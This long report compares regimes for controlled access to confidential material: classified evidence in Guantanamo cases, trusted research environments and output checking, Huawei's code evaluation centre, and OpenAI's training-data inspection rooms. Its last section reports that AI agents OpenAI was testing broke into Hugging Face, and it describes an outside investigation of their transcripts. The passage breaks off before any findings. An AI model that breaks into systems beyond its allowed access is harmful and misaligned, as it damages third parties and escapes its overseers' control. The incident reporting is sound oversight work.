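1. the information is relevant and at least helpful to the prisoner's case;
2. his lawyer needs access to it for the court to review the detention meaningfully;
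3. no alternative would effectively replace the unredacted text.

In *Al Bakri v. Obama*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government argued that it alone could decide whether to share classified information, even with a lawyer who had a clearance and had signed its nondisclosure agreement. The judge cited *Al Odah*, which allows a court to order disclosure.

In the case of Abdulsalam al-Hela, a Yemeni prisoner, the D.C. Circuit (2020) described three levels of access to evidence. Al-Hela saw an unclassified summary and a few excerpts, his lawyers saw most of the classified evidence, and only the judge saw the most sensitive part. Courts can also restrict access to their rulings. The D.C. Circuit (2008) published one Guantanamo opinion with classified passages removed, while lawyers on both sides could read all of it.

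### Rebutting evidence unseen

A prisoner may be the only person who knows why an accusation is false. For example, a secret report may say that an informant saw him at a camp in a particular month. His lawyer can ask him where he was that year, but she cannot tell him who the informant is, so she may never learn whether the informant owed him money and had a reason to want him locked up.

Detainees are at a greater disadvantage when their lawyers have not seen the evidence either. In a 2021 hearing, Judge Patricia Millett asked the government's lawyer how the process could be "remotely fair" when defence lawyers often could not see potentially important evidence, according to The Hill's *Appeals court grapples with constitutional protections for Guantánamo detainees*. NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, argued in its brief *Al-Hela v. Biden* that the constitutional guarantee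 of due process exists partly to prevent the use of evidence that only one side has seen.

The government maintained that prisoners had ample opportunity to challenge their detention. Defenders of CIPA make a similar argument about criminal trials. One defence of the Act, published by Just Security, argues that it protects both national security and due process, and that a trial without such safeguards could expose the secrets at issue. Judges can also check each other's work, as in al-Hela's case, where the appeals judges reviewed the complete record, including the classified evidence.

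In April 2023 the full D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Al-Hela v. Biden*. It held that the procedures satisfied the constitutional protection of habeas corpus and would also satisfy due process. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Guantanamo prisoners have due process rights (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

The ruling settles the legal question in al-Hela's case, but the practical objection remains strong. Adding judges does not make up for the lack of opposing counsel, because no judge has the job of looking for the prisoner's best argument. In *Al Odah*, lawyers who knew that passages were missing challenged the government's certifications, which shows the value of having an opponent. A judge who reviews evidence without defense counsel could appoint an outsider with a clearance to argue the prisoner's side, as the surveillance court does with its advisers.

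Criminal defendants are better protected because material withheld under section 4 is normally evidence they wanted to use, rather than secret proof of their guilt. Even so, the Congressional Research Service mentions a proposal to bar prosecutors from showing a jury classified evidence they have not given the defendant.

### Making secrecy cost something

A judge applying CIPA can make the government lose its case, while a legislator who cannot get a document in a reading room can complain or try to win a vote. Prosecutors therefore have a reason to write a fair summary, since a misleading one could lose them a conviction. The judge is also neutral, like the former judges who decided what Canada's government should publish, but has stronger means of penalizing a refusal.

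The penalty works because the government wants a conviction. In most civil lawsuits, the government can instead invoke the state secrets privilege to resist disclosure that could reasonably endanger national security. If the court accepts the claim, it excludes the evidence entirely. This may weaken the plaintiff's case, even if the suit is about government misconduct. No equivalent of CIPA sets common procedures for these cases. When the secrets belong to a company, judges can order inspection under a protective order.

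The government can also avoid a judge's review by not prosecuting. When the Justice Department declines to prosecute because a trial might expose secrets, CIPA requires officials to record what information they feared would come out, how likely disclosure was and what harm it could do. The Attorney General must report these decisions twice a year to the intelligence committees and to the leaders of both judiciary committees.

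## Trusted research environments for confidential data

Trusted research environments are controlled computer systems where approved researchers analyse confidential data and export only checked results. Statistical offices and health services use them to let thousands of researchers analyse tax, school and medical records, because they want the results published. Courts and intelligence committees, by contrast, admit a few readers to documents that mostly have to stay secret. A researcher usually wants to export a table or an estimate about many people, which the data holder can release without releasing anyone's record, but someone has to check that it doesn't reveal information about individuals.

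The traditional trusted research environment is a supervised room. The US Census Bureau runs a network of these rooms, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, with universities and other research institutions. Researchers work at terminals in a secure lab while the data stay on the Bureau's servers. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) turned to remote access early. In 2003 its board considered a plan for a "virtual" centre, and researchers can now connect to its Secure Research Service from outside its offices.

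Remote access saves travel, but nobody watches the researcher's screen. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) pointed out in *Not fit for Purpose* that a determined user could record the screen and extract the data automatically.

### The Five Safes

The 2003 plan came with a framework for judging whether an arrangement was secure enough, devised by Felix Ritchie, then at ONS. It had four parts, and ONS had added a fifth, on the data themselves, by 2008, according to Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*. The name "Five Safes" dates from the early 2010s. Each part is a question for the data's holder:

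- **Safe projects:** is this a lawful, ethical and worthwhile use of the data?
- **Safe people:** do the researchers have the skills to handle the data, and will they follow the procedures?
- **Safe settings:** how well do the room and the computer system prevent misuse and catch mistakes?
- **Safe data:** is there enough detail for the project, and no more?
- **Safe outputs:** could the results reveal something about a particular person or firm?

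The holder can offset a weak control in one part with stronger ones elsewhere. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with three ways of releasing the same dataset:

| Form of release | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data on the internet | No control | No control | No control | No control | Full anonymisation |
| Licensed download | Online application | Licence | Online guidance | No control | Less detail, for example on location |
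| Secure facility | Application reviewed by staff | Compulsory training | Isolated system | Staff check every output | Direct identifiers, such as names, removed |

A researcher studying air pollution and asthma might need each patient's postcode. An open dataset with postcodes would identify some patients, so the holder would have to remove the postcodes, making the study impossible. In a secure facility, the holder can leave them in because the other four controls are strong.

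The framework has spread well beyond ONS. Australia based its 2022 federal data-sharing law on the same five headings. In *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, Bailie (2025) notes that an official advisory committee in the United States has recommended that federal agencies use the framework more widely.

### Accreditation

When Ritchie devised the framework, a 1947 law governed access to ONS's business data. Its drafters had assumed that the government would use the data only to produce aggregate tables, so each new kind of access required long legal negotiations. A 2007 law created the category of "approved researcher". The Digital Economy Act 2017 then set up accreditation, overseen by the UK Statistics Authority, for projects, people, settings and outputs.

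Researchers who want accreditation take a short course with a test. Their project needs a lawful basis and a clear public benefit. The process is much lighter than a security clearance but, unlike a clearance, it tests whether the person understands how a published statistic can expose someone.

The American system is closer to a read-in. Researchers at the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers go through a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality, and disclosing the data is punishable by up to five years in prison. Projects that use the Census Bureau's own records must also benefit the Bureau's programs.

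That last condition would be awkward for anyone investigating the Bureau. British data holders can also keep some control over publication. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) covers records of children in care and other children who need help from social services. Researchers must give the department ten working days' notice before publishing work based on these records, and need its written consent for any analysis outside their approved use. An academic would probably accept these terms, but they would not suit an overseer investigating the department.

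### Small cells and dominant firms

Output checkers look for disclosure. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) defines disclosure as someone learning something new about another person or organisation from released data.

The simplest test in output checking is a minimum count for each cell of a table. If a cell gives the total sales of two firms, each can subtract its own sales and learn the other's. With three firms this no longer works, unless two of them share their figures. Three is the only minimum with a clear statistical justification, according to *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023), but most organisations now use five or ten to leave a margin for error. ONS's default is ten, which it considers high enough to protect most datasets and easy for staff to check.

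Zeros can also disclose information. If a table shows that no one in a village earns more than £45,000, a reader learns a limit on every villager's earnings. Ritchie calls this class disclosure. It is harmless when the zero is expected, for example if no patient over 80 has a living parent. The Department for Education generally allows zeros. According to *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, UK LLC, a British service for long-term population studies, rejects any output with a count below ten, including zero.

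A cell can pass the minimum count and still reveal one firm's figure if that firm is much larger than the others. Suppose 12 firms have total sales of £100 million. The largest sells £80 million, the second £15 million, and the other ten £5 million between them. The second firm can subtract its own sales from the total to estimate its rival's sales at £85 million, which is only about 6 percent too high.

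Statisticians use dominance rules to catch such cells. One common rule blocks a cell if the largest few contributors account for more than a set share of the total. Another, the p-percent rule, measures how closely the second-largest firm could estimate the largest. If *x*₁ is the largest value and *R* is the sum of everyone's except the top two, the second firm's estimate is too high by exactly *R*. The rule blocks the cell if

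*R* < (*p* / 100) × *x*₁.

With *p* set at 10, the minimum for *R* is £8 million. *R* is only £5 million, so the checker refuses the table. Dominance is harder to check than a count because the table does not show it, so the checker needs the underlying figures or a calculation from the researcher.

### Two safe tables that expose one firm

Differencing means subtracting one released statistic from another to isolate the few people or firms that only one of them covers. Suppose a researcher publishes a table of sales by all firms in a county. A colleague studying domestic industry later publishes the same table without foreign-owned firms.

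| Industry | All firms | Sales | Domestic firms | Sales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 24 | £96.0m | 24 | £96.0m | None |
| Textiles | 15 | £61.5m | 15 | £61.5m | None |
| Machinery | 13 | £88.2m | 12 | £64.7m | 1 firm, £23.5m |

Every cell has more than ten firms. The foreign-owned machinery maker accounts for about a quarter of its industry's sales, so it would pass most dominance tests. But anyone who knows which machinery maker in the county has a foreign owner can work out that it sold £23.5 million. A higher minimum count would not reliably prevent this, because cells of 113 and 112 firms would also differ by one firm.

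Rounding works better, though it makes the tables less useful. If both tables round sales to the nearest £10 million, the machinery figures become £90 million and £60 million, and the missing firms' sales could be between £20 million and £40 million. If the tables also round the number of firms to the nearest five, the counts become 15 and 10, and a reader can no longer tell that only one firm is missing.

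Researchers can cause this problem through ordinary good practice. In an example from Ritchie, mean earnings in a village of 16 people are £49,125. A researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier and reports a mean of £32,400 for the other 15. Multiplying each mean by its number of people gives totals of £786,000 and £486,000, so the excluded person earned £300,000.

A reader can also use subtraction within a single table to work out a small cell that a researcher has blanked out, if the total is still shown. The Department for Education therefore requires researchers to recalculate the total without the hidden cell. For its data on children in care, they may have to hide the next smallest cell as well.

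The hardest cases involve tables from different projects. A checker who sees only the second county table has no reason to refuse it. To catch the problem, she would have to compare it with everything the service has already released and with figures published elsewhere.

### Fixed rules and trained checkers

A fixed rule is quick to apply and lets researchers know in advance what will pass, but it also blocks harmless results. A sentence such as "we compared 5 academies with 5 maintained schools" contains two counts below ten but reveals nothing about any school, so the Department for Education has written an exception for it.

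ONS relies more on judgement. Its staff check outputs against a minimum count of ten, but a researcher can ask to release a smaller count by explaining why it is safe and vital to the research. The data owner must also agree. Ritchie (2021) observes in *Ten is the safest number that there's ever been* that the choice of minimum matters less under this approach, although it still affects how efficiently checkers work.

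The 2023 guide recommends that checkers assume an output is safe, then look for a plausible chain of events that would expose someone. It warns against demanding proof that nobody could ever be identified, because a cautious official can always think of another scenario. This is sensible advice for a service whose purpose is to publish research. Intelligence agencies start by assuming that material is unsafe to release, and they have more reason to, because an exposed informant could die.

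Judging outputs takes trained staff, and there are too few of them to expand these services easily. In June 2024 ONS introduced a single level of clearance for all outputs to speed up checking, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). At UK LLC, the most common reasons for rejecting outputs include low counts and mistakes in hiding them, which suggests that checkers spend much of their time on errors a computer could catch.

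The rate of wrongly released outputs is harder to measure, because someone who works out a neighbour's income from a released table is unlikely to report it.

Sorting outputs by type can save time. Safe Researcher Training (2025), the course material for British researchers, separates "low review" statistics, such as regression coefficients, from "high review" ones, such as tables. Low-review results normally need only administrative checks. A checker must look at the specific numbers in a table and send the table back if they are unsafe.

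Software can do some of the checking. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes a tool that tests results for common problems while the researcher is still working, so the researcher can fix obvious mistakes before submitting anything. It can hide unsafe cells on request, and it gives the checker a summary with reasons. A person still makes the final decision. The tool can apply a minimum count without error, but it can't account for what a reader might already have learned elsewhere, such as from a local newspaper.

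### OpenSAFELY

Most trusted research environments show researchers the records and then check what they take out. OpenSAFELY, an English system for analysing patients' health records, runs their code without showing them the records at all. Its developers include the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute and TPP, a company that processes records for family doctors. *A comprehensive high cost drugs dataset from the NHS in England* describes the procedure:

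1. The researcher specifies the data needed, and OpenSAFELY's tools generate a dummy dataset of invented patients.
2. The researcher writes the analysis on the dummy data, with the code openly available on GitHub, a website for sharing software.
3. When the code runs to completion and passes OpenSAFELY's tests, the system runs it on the real records inside the secure environment.
4. The researcher receives the results, which still need a disclosure check before publication.

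According to *Ursodeoxycholic acid and severe COVID-19 outcomes in a cohort study*, certain Bennett Institute developers and lead investigators, under contract to NHS England, do have access to the real tables, in which codes replace patients' names. They use these tables to build the tools.

OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of the jobs that researchers run, with the code for each, so patients, journalists and rival researchers can see how someone queried the records. Unlike the Justice Department's log of searches by members of Congress, this log shows the data holder nothing about a researcher's work that the public can't also see. An overseer following up a confidential tip would need a log that stayed sealed until the inquiry ended.

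The method suits researchers who know what to ask better than those who are browsing, because dummy patient records cannot include the unusual record that would prompt a new question. OpenSAFELY also leaves out free text, such as doctors' notes. AI transcripts are mostly free text, so an inspector could use the method to count events in them but would still have to read some of them.

### Exporting a trained model

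Some researchers want to take a machine-learning model trained on the records out of the environment, such as one that predicts which patients will return to hospital. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that the usual rules for releasing tables did not adequately cover such requests. Refusing to release models protects patients but prevents other scientists from reproducing the results.

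A model trained on confidential data may retain some of it, which creates a risk of disclosure. Some simple models store actual records to compare new cases with them. A decision tree sorts patients into groups through a series of questions, and if one group contains a single patient, that group reveals as much as a table cell with a count of one. In other models the information is harder to see, but an attacker can still try a membership inference attack, which uses the model's outputs to guess whether a particular person was in the training data. If everyone in the data had HIV, correctly guessing that a person was included would reveal their diagnosis.

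The software in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) tests models by simulating attacks on them before release. The results for individuals matter as well as the average, because an attack that does little better than chance across 10,000 patients may still identify a few with rare conditions almost every time.

Simulated attacks can take a lot of computing. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) proposes first checking the model's training settings and structure, which takes less computing, so that staff need to run the full attacks on fewer models. Passing these checks does not prove that a model is safe. According to the paper, the UK's data protection regulator recognises the risk but offers general advice instead of practical tools.

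### UK Biobank's missing exit check

Without output checking, participants' data can end up being offered for sale, as happened at UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic and health data on half a million volunteers. In April 2026 a researcher who asked for anonymity warned the charity about a listing on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. UK Biobank then found two more.

According to a report by UK Biobank (2026), a postgraduate student used a registered colleague's login in one case, and a temporary employee got in through a registered researcher's account in another. The files contained no names or addresses. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought them, though its report acknowledges that there was little opportunity to verify events independently.

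UK Biobank originally let approved researchers download data if they promised to delete it afterwards. In mid-2024 it moved almost all of them to its own online platform and restricted downloads of participants' records. Researchers could still export their results, and nobody checked whether the exported files contained participants' records. BMJ Group's *Trust without safeguards* called UK Biobank an outlier, because other British data services have long separated access to data from the release of results.

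The charity closed the platform and promised not to reopen it without output checks. It planned to start with manual checks and expected an automated system in early 2027. Manual checking will be slow because more than 22,000 researchers have used the data.

The report's claim that the incident "should no longer be possible" once checks are in place is too confident. A checker would spot an ordinary file with one row per participant, but UK Biobank believes the people responsible modified the data before exporting them. The 2023 guide assumes that researchers are honest, because a checker probably could not detect deliberately falsified results.

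It is also unclear how much harm the exposed data could do. Shortly before the listings came to light, Rocher and Morley (2026) argued in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* that people in such datasets are often vulnerable to re-identification and that the charity had played down earlier leaks. UK Biobank's own report found a lack of hard evidence about the risk and recommended outside research.

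### Critics of the Five Safes

Culnane and colleagues argue that the Five Safes are more like a "house of cards" than a set of controls that balance one another. If an organisation trusts the wrong person, the project description may be false, a remote setting offers little protection, and the outputs may be dishonest. They also object that the framework has no objective standard of safety, does not require repeated assessment, and does not favour strong technical methods such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to statistics so that the results barely depend on any one person. In their view, an organisation can follow the framework and still call unsafe data safe.

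Green and Ritchie reply that "safe" was always meant as a matter of degree in each of the five parts, and that the data holder has to consider all five together. They reject a numerical score because it would depend on guesses about what an attacker knows and wants. Differential privacy also requires judgement, since somebody must decide how much noise to add, and that depends on who will see the results.

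The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Green and Ritchie accept that the controls depend on one another and that using the framework does not guarantee good practice. They mention a British government organisation that declared itself "Five Safes compliant", a claim they call meaningless. They blame such failures on the organisation, not the framework. Ritchie has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is fair, if incomplete. A checklist that covered outputs would have exposed UK Biobank's gap to anyone who completed it honestly.

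Bailie defends the framework differently, using contextual integrity, a theory that judges the sharing of information by the norms of the setting it came from. He matches the framework's five parts to the theory's categories, such as who receives the information and on what terms. This helps answer the complaint that the framework has little to do with privacy, but it does not supply the measurable standard that Culnane and colleagues want.

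Their criticism is strongest where the holder both completes and assesses the checklist. Britain's accreditation system partly addresses this by making the UK Statistics Authority responsible for approval, although ONS is the authority's executive office. An overseer would do better to have someone independent of the holder test the controls, for example by trying to export a file that should be blocked.

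## Company source code and AI training data in inspection rooms

Unlike statistical offices, which open their records because they want the research done, companies usually open their source code or training data because a government makes it a condition of doing business or a judge orders it. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, let British reviewers examine its code from 2010 so that it could keep selling equipment to British networks. In 2024 OpenAI began showing its training data to authors and newspapers that were suing it for copyright infringement. Both companies supplied the place or the machines that the reviewers used.

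### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff searched Huawei's hardware and software for flaws and for hidden code that a hostile state could exploit. Huawei owned and funded the centre, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed the work. People knew the office as "The Cell", according to *For Britain, China remains a ‘threat’* (Edwards, 2026).

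Permanent staff had to pass Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. This typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort in the meantime. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The NCSC, the phone companies and the centre set priorities together, and the NCSC approved the final programme, so Huawei did not choose what the reviewers examined. However, the board complained that a contractual matter, which it did not explain, had limited the NCSC's choice in practice during 2020.

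In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to employ the reviewers. A review summarised by the UK Government kept the reviewers inside Huawei, mainly because employees would have full access to equipment, code and design teams, but gave GCHQ the leading role in senior appointments.

The review also recommended stronger oversight, and an Oversight Board began work in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it in 2020, with a Huawei executive as deputy and other members from government and the telecoms industry. Each year the board commissioned an audit of whether the centre could work without undue influence from Huawei's headquarters. Auditors from Ernst & Young, who also held Developed Vetting clearance, checked the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting. For 2020 they found four lapses. In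 one, Huawei was late in renewing the letter that gave the centre's managing director authority over money and staff. In another, six of the nine hardware deliveries the centre had requested arrived late. The board accepted that the lapses were minor and judged the centre's independence robust.

The board had agreed that the auditors would not examine physical access to the building or electronic access to its computers. A good audit result therefore showed that Huawei had not underfunded the centre or steered its work, but it could not rule out that someone at Huawei was watching the reviewers' screens, as CIA staff had monitored the Senate's investigators.

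Although Huawei paid the reviewers, the board described "serious and systematic defects" in the company's software engineering in 2019, according to Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* (2019). Huawei's programmers used unsafe functions and suppressed warnings from security tools. The NCSC did not blame the defects on the Chinese state, but any attacker can exploit careless code. The board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term, according to BetaNews. Huawei fixed the individual vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020, but the board found "no overall improvement" in quality that year.

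### Matching the code to the network

For most of its first decade, the centre could not show that the code its staff read was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code as text, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that equipment runs. Huawei sent source code to the centre and binaries to the phone companies, so a reviewer could spend months reading source code that did not match the binaries in use.

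The proof would work like this:

1. Huawei gives the centre the complete source code, with the exact compilers, settings and third-party components it used.
2. The centre's staff build their own binary on their own machines.
3. A phone company copies the binary from working equipment, and the staff compute its hash.
4. The staff compare that hash with the hash of their own build. If the two match, the equipment is running the code they read.

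The fourth step often fails for innocent reasons. A compiler may write the build time or a folder name into the binary, and a newer version may arrange the instructions differently. Changing even one byte produces a different hash, so two builds of the same source code may not match. Staff can compare the files byte by byte, but they may find thousands of harmless differences, and a backdoor might need only a few bytes.

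A reproducible build removes these accidental differences. The manufacturer keeps the tools and settings constant and strips out the timestamps, so anyone who builds the program gets the same file. A mismatch then means that the code or the tools differ. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reported that the NCSC wanted such builds for every Huawei product in Britain.

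Huawei's development process made it difficult to match binaries. British officials, reviewers and phone companies planned a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017 to discuss progress on this, according to Commsrisk. The NCSC had also found that Huawei did not properly control some security-critical software from other suppliers, and a reviewer who does not know which version of a component went into a product cannot rebuild that product.

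By the end of 2020, Huawei had supplied eight builds that met the NCSC's standard, and it promised that all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from that December would meet it too. The standard was somewhat looser than requiring identical files, since it allowed differences that Huawei could easily explain. Each software update needs a new comparison, because the proof covers only the binary that was compared.

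Even a perfect match can hide a backdoor, because a compiler that has been tampered with can insert the same backdoor into every build of clean source code. The UK Government's *Huawei Draft Designated Vendor Direction* took account of this risk. It would have barred phone companies from using most remaining Huawei equipment unless the centre had first received the equipment and any information the NCSC specified, including details of the tools used to make it.

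### The centre after the 5G ban

American sanctions, not a discovery in Banbury, led to Huawei's removal from Britain's 5G networks. In May 2020 the United States tightened its restrictions on products made for Huawei with American technology. The NCSC concluded that it and the centre might no longer be able to provide enough assurance about some new products, and the government announced the ban in July. Bryant told Parliament in October 2024 that two legal deadlines for removing equipment remained, the end of 2025 and the end of 2027 (*Huawei*, 2024).

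Much less is public about the centre now. The government has not published an Oversight Board report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*. The science department has since said that the oversight committee's work has ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The company that holds the centre still exists and filed a routine confirmation of its details in December 2025, according to CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*. Edwards wrote about the office in the past tense a month later. It is unclear how much code anyone still examines there. The public could see both the defects and the limits of the inspection in the board's reports, and departmental governance provides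 no obvious substitute for them.

### Inspection rooms in American lawsuits

American courts have long used similar rooms for source code, mostly in patent cases. Under a protective order, the owner of the code puts it on an isolated computer for the other side's lawyers and experts to inspect. In The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room cut off from the internet, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

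In 2024 OpenAI agreed to an inspection room for its training data as well, in a deal with authors who were suing it in California, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Futurism noted that this was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see the data. A federal magistrate judge adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The table compares these terms, as TechStory described them, with two standard source code orders: the model order of the federal court in Northern California and the default standard of the one in Delaware.

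| | Northern California model order | Delaware default standard | OpenAI training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Office of the owner's lawyers, or another agreed place | With an independent custodian | OpenAI's San Francisco office |
| Computer | No internet or network | Stand-alone | No internet or network |
| Copies | Paper copies of limited portions needed for court papers, depositions or trial | None without the owner's agreement or a court order | No copying of data into notes |
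| Owner's role during inspection | May watch, but only to prevent copying (an optional clause) | No access to the computer | Supervises the transfer of notes |

Visitors to OpenAI's room signed nondisclosure agreements and could not bring in phones, computers or cameras. They typed their notes on a computer that OpenAI provided. At the end of each day they moved the notes to another device while representatives of OpenAI, the opposing side, supervised. The Capitol's trade room had a stricter rule on notes, which senators had to leave behind.

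Neither standard order sets a maximum number of pages. Parties often negotiate one, commonly a few dozen consecutive pages and a few hundred in total, because anyone with a scanner can turn paper back into usable code. A program with two million lines would fill 40,000 pages at 50 lines per page, so a 500-page limit would release 1.25 percent of it. That is plenty if the patent covers one function, but much less useful for showing that a safety check is missing from the whole program, because that claim covers all 40,000 pages.

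Page limits matter even less for training data, because a copyright owner has to search an enormous number of documents to find and count her works. Above all, she needs to take away the list of matches.

The Northern California model order defines an expert as a specialist hired for the case who has never worked for either party or a competitor and does not expect to. This definition keeps rivals' engineers out of the inspection room, but in AI cases it also excludes many of the people who have built large models. A party must tell the other side who its expert is before that expert sees the most sensitive material. The other side may object, and the judge decides if the two sides cannot agree.

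The Delaware standard deals best with the difficulty at Banbury. The owner must supply a list of every file on the computer with its hash, the kind of inventory that the Senate's investigators lacked at the CIA's site. If the court thinks files may be missing, the owner must also supply the tools to rebuild the program. The standard specifies MD5, an old hash for which a dishonest owner could prepare two different files with the same value, so a modern order should specify a stronger one. A hash list proves only that the files have not changed since someone made it. To show that a dataset on the inspection computer is the one used to train a model, the company would need hashes recorded at the time of training.

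### The search work that OpenAI erased

OpenAI gave the New York newspapers two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) to search its training data. The newspapers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching from November 1, 2024. On November 14, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines, according to the newspapers' letter to the court, which Austin (2024) and MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* reported.

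OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not the folder structure or file names. The newspapers said that without these, they could not use the recovered data to work out where their articles appeared in the training data, and that they had to redo much of the work. They had no reason to believe that OpenAI had erased the material deliberately, but they argued that the episode showed OpenAI was better placed to search its own data.

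OpenAI's lawyers replied that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that the change had removed the folder structure and some file names from one drive. They said the drive was meant only for temporary storage and that there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

The two accounts differ over who caused the problem and how serious it was, but they agree that OpenAI's engineers could alter the disk on which the opposing side kept its work. Anyone who could do that could probably also read the search programs and learn how the newspapers hoped to prove copying.

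As in the CIA's dispute with the Senate, the readers needed separate storage for their own work. The newspapers or a neutral technician could have run that storage while OpenAI kept control of a read-only copy of the training data. Regular backups, encrypted with a key only the newspapers held, would have protected the work even from an honest mistake. OpenAI could still have inspected what left the system to make sure nobody was exporting the dataset.

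### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which record what users typed and what the model replied, because these could show whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. Unlike source code, the logs raised a privacy problem because they contained the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

The first dispute was over OpenAI's deletion of output logs. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang raised the concern that a user who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete the evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). On May 13 she ordered OpenAI to preserve all its output logs, including chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected in *The New York Times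 Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and was not supported by evidence.

Objections to a magistrate judge's order go to the district judge, who overturns the order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. The district judge here, Sidney Stein, upheld the preservation order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had infringed copyright. The parties later agreed to end the general duty to keep new deleted chats, and OpenAI stopped keeping them that September.

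The parties next disputed who would search the logs. OpenAI had tens of billions of them, and the parties settled on a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, or to supply general figures on how people used ChatGPT. The newspapers refused, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

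Stein affirmed her order on January 5, 2026. Conversations that did not contain the newspapers' work could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. If 20,000 conversations in a sample of 20 million contained copied articles, the rate would be one in a thousand, but a reader who received only those 20,000 could not calculate it. The newspapers would also have had to trust OpenAI's search to find every match.

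According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang considered users' privacy sufficiently protected because the sample was a tiny part of the logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the newspapers could do with the conversations. Particle.news' *Judge Reaffirms Order Requiring OpenAI to Produce 20 Million De‑Identified ChatGPT Logs* adds that only lawyers, not the newspapers' reporters or executives, would get access.

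These are serious protections, but removing names hides people's identities less well in conversations than in tables. A user who tells ChatGPT about a rare illness, a divorce and a job in a small town may be recognisable to a neighbour. The court also let copies leave OpenAI's custody, so the users depended on the newspapers' lawyers to keep those copies secure. An inspection room could have reduced that risk while letting the newspapers' experts run their own searches on the full sample, provided OpenAI could neither see nor erase their work.

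### Claims that the newspapers could not check

*News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reported that after Stein's ruling, the newspapers asked for sanctions and for millions of deleted chats that OpenAI might still be able to retrieve. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles. She postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

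By July the newspapers were asking for financial penalties and other sanctions. They accused OpenAI of misleading the court for two years about its ability to search its training data and output logs for their work. They said a deposition showed that OpenAI could have provided the data they had long sought. This account comes from The New York Times (2026), itself a plaintiff, and outsiders cannot judge the accusation because the public version of the deposition is largely blacked out.

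If that is true, the newspapers' experts spent those 150 hours in 2024 on searches that OpenAI could have run or made much easier. The inspection terms governed what readers could do with the data on the machines but gave them no independent way to find out what other tools and records OpenAI had. A neutral expert with access to OpenAI's engineers and internal systems could have checked the company's statements before the judge had to rely on them.

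## Outside investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers visit its offices to read its internal records of the attack. OpenAI could set most of the terms because nobody had ordered it to allow the visit, whereas a judge had ordered it to produce ChatGPT's logs in the copyright case.

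Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and worked under contract to METR. METR published their findings and the terms of their access on August 26, 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

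### The terms of access

The two sides reached an agreement on July 29. With later extensions, the arrangement came to this:

- The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits. OpenAI had originally planned one visit of two days.
- OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13.
- They read from about 1,300 transcripts, the logs of single AI runs, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.
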